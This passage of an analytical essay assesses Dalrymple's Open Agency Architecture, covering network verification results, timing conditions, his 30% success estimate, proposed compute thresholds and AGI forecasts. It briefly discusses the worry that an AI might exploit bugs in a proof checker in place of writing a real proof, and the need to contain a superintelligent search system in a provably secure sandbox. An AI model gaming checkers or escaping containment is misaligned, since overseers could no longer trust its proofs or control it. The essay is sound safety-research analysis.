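| Classifiers trained to be easy to verify | Tiny changes do not alter the label | 38 of 60 |

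Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and they usually far outnumber the neurons. The collision-warning networks have 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. When researchers first checked them, some questions took days to answer and some checks never finished. In 2026 three programs answered all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes each. The last row is low partly because the designers deliberately included questions that the best program had previously failed to answer.

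The control tasks are the closest to what Dalrymple needed. The programs had to show that, for every state within set bounds, a system which starts safe remains safe. They succeeded with at most six quantities and a few thousand parameters, while a world model might have millions of quantities. The policy to be verified would not have to be as large as a leading chatbot, because Dalrymple wanted the superintelligent system to hand over its plan as "a much smaller policy network" and proposed to penalise complicated plans. But the network would still act on a world far more complicated than a drone.

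AI has already sped up this field in a way that Dalrymple did not describe, by writing better search programs. This serves the same purpose as the AI he imagined, which would guide each search. Over two months, Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak had Claude write Vibecheck, the program that came second in 2026. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, and the organisers found none of its answers wrong. The winner, which several universities had developed over years, settled 3,164.

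Some of the other programs did give wrong answers, and the fourth-placed one had 94 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers generally discover a false "proved" only when another program finds a counterexample, because they do not yet require programs to supply a proof that others can check. Ladner and colleagues list this requirement as a longer-term goal. Dalrymple's plan needs checkable proofs from the start, because nobody trusts the AI that searches for them.

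A proof about the mathematical network also may not hold for the software that runs it, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers off. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) covers tools that analyse the actual code, including rounding, and puts their upper limit at networks of 64 to 512 neurons. By that stricter standard, the field was still about where Kolly and Segerie placed it in 2017. Joining a proof about a network to a larger proof about the world is also difficult. In slides for a 2026 workshop, Matthew Daggitt warns that just writing the network down may crash a general-purpose proof assistant such as Lean.

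The plan also needed a verified program to check the finished proofs, and this part is much further along. In 2026 people used AI to find bugs in Lean's checker and its rivals, and some worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Joachim Breitner responded by writing a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, as he describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). The Lean community used it on the Riemann hypothesis just after he finished it. He has not yet seen an AI exploit a checker bug unprompted.

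### Useful before dangerous

The fourth premise is about timing. Let *U* be the date when AI can write the world model, *W* the time it then takes to finish the model and prove a policy safe, and *D* the date when someone can build dangerous AI. The plan needs

*U* + *W* ≤ *D*,

unless governments or companies manage to postpone *D*. If AI became good enough in 2026 and the remaining work took four years, dangerous AI would have to stay out of reach until 2030.

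Kolly and Segerie doubted that even *U* came before *D*. They thought the modellers would have to be more capable than an AI that can publish papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They regarded that ability as the threshold for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. If so, AI could help with the modelling only after the danger had begun. They called this the main technical crux and concluded that the plan would need "robust global coordination". They also thought an AI that helps with alignment research would be much easier to build than one that writes the world model, so OpenAI's plan to hand that research to AI might be more realistic.

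Dalrymple did not answer this point in their post. He came closest in August 2023, when a reader asked how anyone could tell whether a superintelligent AI's argument was manipulative. He replied that people should settle questions of value while drafting the specification, with AI assistants that are "not smarter-than-human". He had in mind "cognitive emulation", a proposal from Leahy's company Conjecture for AI that reasons in humanlike steps people can follow. His plan for the world model was similar, since he wanted human-level systems to formalise the science.

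This is not enough to answer Kolly and Segerie. An AI as good as a human expert in every science is also as good as a human machine-learning researcher, and a company could run thousands of copies day and night. Although no copy would be smarter than a human, together they might still start the process that Kolly and Segerie feared. Cognitive emulation could make the modellers safer, but it would not stop another company from using equally capable AI to build something more powerful.

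Dalrymple wrote that "dangerous capabilities will be required" for part of the plan, and he relied on international rules to control the computing power behind them. The superintelligent system that searches for policies and proofs would run inside a sealed computing environment. Engineers would have to prove that this environment was secure before anyone trained a model large enough to cause a serious accident. He cited HACMS, an American military research programme on software that resists hacking, as evidence that this was possible but would take a great deal of work. That work is part of *W*, and it has to be finished before the most powerful AI is available to help with the proofs.

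The premise also depends on how much new understanding the modellers need. One reader of the December 2022 proposal suspected that to build the model, an AI would have to learn a lot that people do not already know, and considered this the dangerous step in any such plan. If the modellers only have to organise known science, as Dalrymple expected, weaker AI might be enough. He was also unusually optimistic about what people could do with weaker AI. Greenblatt, who was very sceptical, recalls disagreeing with him about whether AI systems from before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory for a year without people, at more than a tenth of normal productivity. If Dalrymple was right about such systems, *U* could come years earlier than Kolly and Segerie assumed.

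By late 2026 AI had probably passed their conference-paper threshold. The Riemann proof is far beyond an ordinary conference paper, and Vibecheck, a piece of computer science, beat most of the specialists in its field. AI was still not improving itself without people, which suggests they had set the threshold too low. A good paper needs one result that works, which people can pick out from many failures, whereas improving a leading model takes a long series of results and a great deal of computing power.

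They also expected AI to become good at machine-learning research before it could formalise science, which they thought was harder. That may have been wrong, because AI became good at formalising mathematics at around the same time as it became good at machine-learning research. Nobody has yet shown the same for chemistry or ecology, and a direct test would need the language that ARIA's mathematicians are still working on. Dalrymple's schedule had put the language first, but AI learned to write millions of lines of formal text while the language was unfinished. *U* therefore now depends at least as much on the mathematicians as on the AI.

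## The assumption that there would be enough time before transformative AI

The remaining condition was that *D*, the date when someone can build dangerous AI, not come too soon. Dalrymple clearly thought *D* was close, but the main OAA documents contain no year or probability for it.

In the comments on Dalrymple's December 2022 proposal, someone suggested building AIs that people could trust without vetting everything they do. Dalrymple replied that he would prefer that, but was afraid such plans "will not reach success before AGI gets built anyway" unless others built a defensive system at the same time. In *AI Neorealism* he had written that, "given current timelines", aligning an AI with everything people value was probably not on the critical path. These remarks put AGI ahead of a full solution to alignment without dating either. Someone who expected AGI in thirty years could say the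 same if they thought the full solution needed fifty, so "short timelines" might have meant five years or twenty.

The closest he came to giving a number was in the title of a talk, *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines* (2023). Uploading means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. He gave the talk at a meeting near Oxford on 22–23 May 2023, about a month after the roadmap appeared, according to the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). Ten years from then is 2033. "Given" could introduce either his own expectation or a premise he adopted for the talk, since many people in the field had recently moved their dates earlier. Although a title is weak evidence, ten years was probably close to what he believed, because it fits his other remarks from those months.

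*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written dialogue from November 2023, includes Dalrymple's earlier statement that his scanning plan might produce human uploads "before 2040, maybe even faster, given unlimited funding". The date refers only to uploads, though readers could easily mistake it for an AI forecast. His estimate of the scanning cost also assumes a ten-year deadline, which he did not explain. Scanning a brain expanded for microscopy would require about 1.9 × 10^14 seconds of microscope time. Finishing in ten years, or about 3 × 10^8 seconds, would therefore take some 600,000 microscopes, which would cost about $120 billion at $200,000 each. One reader objected that 2040 was probably too late, because somebody would use the same computing power to build another kind of AI first. Dalrymple wrote that he was not pursuing uploading partly because he did not think it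 would save the world even if it worked, but he did not mention the timing of AI as a reason.

The roadmap's dates are only weak evidence of when he expected dangerous AI. A company agreement at the end of 2028 would be useless if somebody had already built dangerous AI, so he must have thought there was a fair chance that nobody would have by then. But he need not have thought this likely. Someone who put the chance of dangerous AI before 2029 at 60% could still sensibly plan for the other 40%, because a plan of this size could not help in the faster cases. The 2029 date is even weaker evidence, since he chose it with the patience of accelerationists in mind.

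### Thirty per cent

In August 2023 a reader of *A list of core AI safety problems* doubted that the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism and boundaries would be finished in time, or would lead to algorithms efficient enough for such an ambitious project. Dalrymple said that was basically correct. He described the OAA as a research agenda with a story about how to put the results together, and added, "Even I think it's only about 30% likely to work in time." He wrote that he would have loved a more feasible plan, and that finding one was still an open problem.

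The phrase "in time" came from the reader, and neither the reader nor Dalrymple defined it. The natural meaning is "before someone builds dangerous AI", but that date depends partly on whether governments restrict large training runs, and the same list calls for such restrictions. If Dalrymple's 30% assumed the restrictions would be in force, his overall estimate should have been lower. For example, it would be 15% if he gave the restrictions an even chance and thought the plan hopeless without them. If the 30% already accounted for the political uncertainty, he must have thought the technical work had a more than 30% chance of succeeding.

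"Work" is also unclear. It could mean that a system with a valid proof exists, or that people have deployed it and ended the acute risk period. Dalrymple also did not say how much of the other 70% was the chance that the plan would arrive too late and how much was the chance that it could never succeed. Anyone deciding whether to support a slowdown would want to know this, because extra years help only if the problem is lateness.

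A simple calculation shows how someone could be fairly confident about every part of the plan and still expect the whole to fail. If it needs four independent conditions and each has a 74% chance, then all four hold with probability

0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 ≈ 0.30.

If Dalrymple's figure were a product of separate probabilities, the obvious factors would be his four hypotheses. He was more confident about the one on time limits. If that one had a 95% chance, the other three would need about 68% each to give his figure. He never said he had calculated it this way, and it was more likely a judgement about the plan as a whole.

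The conditions are also unlikely to be independent. Dalrymple expected the search for proofs to rely on a good framework for world modelling, so one success in the mathematics would help with both the model and the proofs. Suppose there is an even chance that such a framework arrives early. If it does, each of the four conditions has a 90% chance, and otherwise each has 58%. Every condition still has a 74% chance overall, but the chance that all four hold is

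½ × 0.90^4 + ½ × 0.58^4 ≈ 0.38.

Other connections reduce the total. Rapid progress in AI produces better modellers sooner, but it also brings *D* nearer, so "AI is good enough to help" and "there is still time to use it" tend not to both be true. With both kinds of connection, nobody can work out from the 30% what Dalrymple thought of any single part.

### A halt of at least a year

The halt of at least a year that Kolly and Segerie thought necessary would have improved the odds by moving *D*. Because Dalrymple's method took more resources than ordinary training, they expected the project to need AI very close to AGI before it could finish. By then, a company that ignored the method could probably build AGI first.

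They did not explain why they chose a year. The year can hardly include building the world model, so it presumably covers the last steps, training a policy and proving it safe. In that case the halt solves only a small part of the timing problem. If the companies stop for a year, *D* moves back by about a year, which is enough for a project that would have finished six months late but not for one that needs four more years.

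The halt would also have to begin at the right time. If the companies stopped before their models could write formal science, the project would not get the tools it was waiting for. But by the time the models could clearly do this, the companies might be months from building something dangerous and have the most to gain from continuing.

How much a company loses by halting depends on what the others do. If the leading companies double the computing power behind their largest models every six months, a company that halts alone for a year restarts with a quarter of its rivals' computing power. If they all halt, none of them falls behind the others. Turan and colleagues called the extra burden an "alignment tax", the usual term for what a developer gives up by choosing a safer method. They thought it would be good if every major company accepted it, since slower progress would leave more time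 for work on safety and ethics.

Persuading people to accept a one-year halt has not become much easier. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay about pacing the development of frontier AI. He called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but said his company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He argued that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thought such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

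### Limits on computing power

The rules Dalrymple proposed in July 2023 would have acted earlier and more gradually. Government or international inspectors would monitor runs above a size he called the Frontier threshold, and the default ban would apply to runs above the Horizon threshold.

The inspectors could not have any past or present conflict of interest with the company. They would receive a fixed share of the run's computing budget for tests, such as checks for dangerous abilities, and could pause the run if the model seemed too dangerous for the precautions in place. The company could appeal. Going above the Horizon threshold would require approval from a supermajority of an international board of experts and from every party to the rules.

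Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, because Dalrymple wanted to avoid the sudden jump in capabilities that might follow the end of a pause. The board would lower them quickly, by vote, whenever researchers found a way to get more out of the same computing. For example, if the Horizon threshold started at 100 units and rose by 0.1% a day, it would reach 144 after a year. If someone then discovered how to train an equally capable model with half the computing, the board could cut the threshold to 72. Without the cut, companies could use the discovery to train more capable models than the threshold had previously allowed.

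Dalrymple also tried to stop companies from splitting a large training run into small ones. The count would include the compute used to train the model that a company started from and any models that had generated its training data, going back to before September 2021. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute to adjust a model that took 60 units to train, using text from another model that took 50. The total would be 111 units, above a limit of 100. Lower-precision arithmetic would count for slightly less, with an 8-bit multiplication counting as 1 operation and a 16-bit multiplication as 1.2.

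The number of years such rules could gain depends on where the thresholds start and how fast they rise, and Dalrymple left both to negotiation. He left licensing developers, tracking specialised chips and verifying the size of training runs for later work. These measures are most of what is needed to enforce the rules worldwide, and in August he wrote that the rules had to be "effectively-global". He thought this was possible because dangerous abilities seemed, "for now", to need large amounts of hardware, which governments could control as they do very dangerous substances. As training became more efficient, the thresholds would have to fall, until inspectors had to monitor ordinary data centres.

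The rules could also have delayed Dalrymple's own project. Training the superintelligent system that was to search for policies and proofs would probably have put the consortium above the Horizon threshold. The consortium would then have had to persuade the expert board that its precautions were good enough and get the consent of every party. He may have welcomed that as a safeguard, but any estimate of how long the plan would take should include the time for this approval.

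### Whether every company would join

Kolly and Segerie warned that the plan "could fail rapidly" if AGI came sooner than expected or if the major companies could not all agree. Full agreement becomes less likely as the number of companies grows. If five companies each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five would agree is 59%.

In the annex to their post, Dalrymple answered that the OAA gave companies a reason to join. They would build a safer AI together, and formal bargaining over the goals would give each party a result it preferred to the race. He said this works only if the people in charge believe that even the winner of the race would face a real chance of existential catastrophe. He was more optimistic than some others that many of them already believed this. In *AI Neorealism* he had also expected negotiators to accept a slower or more expensive strategy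 than its rivals once it was clear that everyone would be better off.

The argument is stronger for some companies than for others. Suppose a company values winning the race at 100, a share in a safe joint project at 20, and either losing or a catastrophe at 0. Write *p* for its chance of winning and *c* for the chance that winning ends in catastrophe. It should join if

100 × *p* × (1 − *c*) < 20.

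A company with a 10% chance of winning should join regardless of how dangerous it thinks racing is, because racing is worth at most 10. A front-runner with a 40% chance should join only if it puts *c* above 50%. If it puts *c* at 20%, which most people would consider a terrible risk, racing is still worth 32. The offer therefore appeals most to the companies that are behind, even though the front-runner's participation matters most to the plan.

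These numbers may be too pessimistic. If transformative AI creates enormous wealth, a fifth of it might be worth nearly as much to a company as the whole. If the share is valued at 80, even the front-runner should join at any level of risk. Dalrymple's optimism is easiest to defend on this assumption. The argument would not persuade an executive who cares about being first, or who distrusts whoever would control the joint project.

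The bargaining method does not settle the matter. In the comments on his August list, Dalrymple explained that the randomly drawn dictator could choose only among outcomes that leave everyone at least as well off as in a world with "no superintelligence". But a chief executive would compare the offer with the company's prospects in the race, which might look much better. The reader he was answering thought the guarantee might also rule out every outcome. If two people each believe heretics must suffer, and everyone on Earth is a heretic to at least one of them, any improvement in anyone's life leaves one of the two worse off by their own standards.

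The computing rules would give companies less reason to stay out of the consortium, because a company outside it could not legally train a much larger model while the Horizon threshold was in force. But then countries would have to agree instead of companies, and a country that hosted a leading developer would have the same reasons to hold out. Greenblatt, whose review also covers the technical problems, wrote that even assuming everything else worked, the politics of paying for the method would be among his main disagreements with Dalrymple.

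Dalrymple suggested that early versions of the OAA could make the negotiations easier. People deciding how to divide research money or computing power could build a simple shared model of the situation, more detailed than a feeling that slowing down is good or bad, and use the software to look for bargains that suit everyone.

### Forecasts of 2022–2023 and of late 2026

Dalrymple later recalled allowing at most ten years for the whole plan, counting from 2022. If it took all ten, a consortium that started building in 2029 would finish around 2032. Other people's forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive indicate how likely the consortium was to have those three years.

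Some of the shortest timelines to AGI came from readers of the OAA proposal. One person who commented on it in its December 2022 form would have been surprised not to see AGI that surpasses humans within five years, or by about the end of 2027. This commenter was working on an approach that was based on simulations closer to video games and assumed less time than the OAA did, but was already worried that there was not enough time even for this approach.

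Specialists disagreed widely about when transformative AI would arrive. *AI Timelines*, a discussion from November 2023, gives three researchers' median estimates of when AI could do 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy said 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch said 40. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, named after a forecasting tournament, collects other estimates. In October 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus gave even odds of a weak form of AGI by 2028 and a strong form by 2040. In January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31%. The tournament's superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, had earlier put it at about 1%, judged by whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed.

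By late 2026, most prominent forecasts had moved earlier. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years (*"It's Soon"*, Free Press Journal, October 2026). Shane Legg, another founder, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026). *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought Kokotajlo and Erdil together again. Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

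Patel, a podcaster, has also shortened his forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, and notes that there are many sceptics.

| Forecast | Made in | Date it points to | Compared with a start in 2029 |
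|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter: AGI that surpasses humans | around December 2022 | by about 2027 | Before the start |
| Metaculus: weak AGI, even odds | October 2022 | 2028 | Just before the start |
| Dalrymple's talk title | May 2023 | 2033 | 4 years after |
| Cotra: remote jobs, median | November 2023 | 2036 | 7 years after |
| Metaculus: strong AGI, even odds | October 2022 | 2040 | 11 years after |
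| Erdil: remote jobs, median | November 2023 | 2063 | 34 years after |
| Kokotajlo: superintelligence | November 2026 | 2027 | Before the start |
| Legg: Minimal AGI, 65% | November 2026 | before 2028 | Over a year before |
| Hassabis: AGI | October 2026 | 2028–2029 | At about the start |
| Patel: superintelligence | November 2026 | by 2030 | At most about a year after |
| Erdil: full automation, median | November 2026 | 2040 | 11 years after |

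The events in the table differ a good deal. An AI that meets Legg's minimal standard might be roughly what the roadmap calls near-AGI. If so, the consortium would have capable modellers from its first day. It would still need something, such as the computing limits, to hold back more powerful systems while it worked, and governments would have had to agree on those limits before 2029.

Under Hassabis's forecast, the consortium would begin just as AGI arrived. If AGI arrived in mid-2029 and was dangerous, a one-year halt would delay the danger until mid-2030, at least a year and a half before the consortium could finish. Under Patel's forecast, the consortium would have roughly a year before superintelligence, or two with a one-year halt. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, starting the consortium in 2029 would be pointless.

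The ten-year timeline in Dalrymple's talk title would have suited his schedule much better. With dangerous AI in 2033 and the plan complete by 2032, he would have had a year to spare, or two with a halt. That margin is small for a project with so many unfinished parts, but the dates are consistent. His later statements imply less time. In January 2026, Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reported his projection that AI would be able to automate a full day of research and development work by late that year. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed that this projection was cautious, at least in mathematics. The Tribune's *What the UK-based researcher is warning about AI in about 5 years*, about the same interview, describes his concern about systems that do almost everything people can, but faster, cheaper and better. Five years from then is early 2031, before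 the consortium would have finished.

Of the late-2026 forecasts in the table, only Erdil's leaves comfortable time, and he too has moved his forecast earlier. In 2023 his median for automating remote jobs was about 2063, and his median for full automation, which sounds harder, is now 2040. The eleven years from 2029 to 2040 would be enough even for a consortium that took three times as long as Dalrymple's estimate implies. But Erdil puts half of the probability before 2040, and he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, in which case the consortium would start too late.
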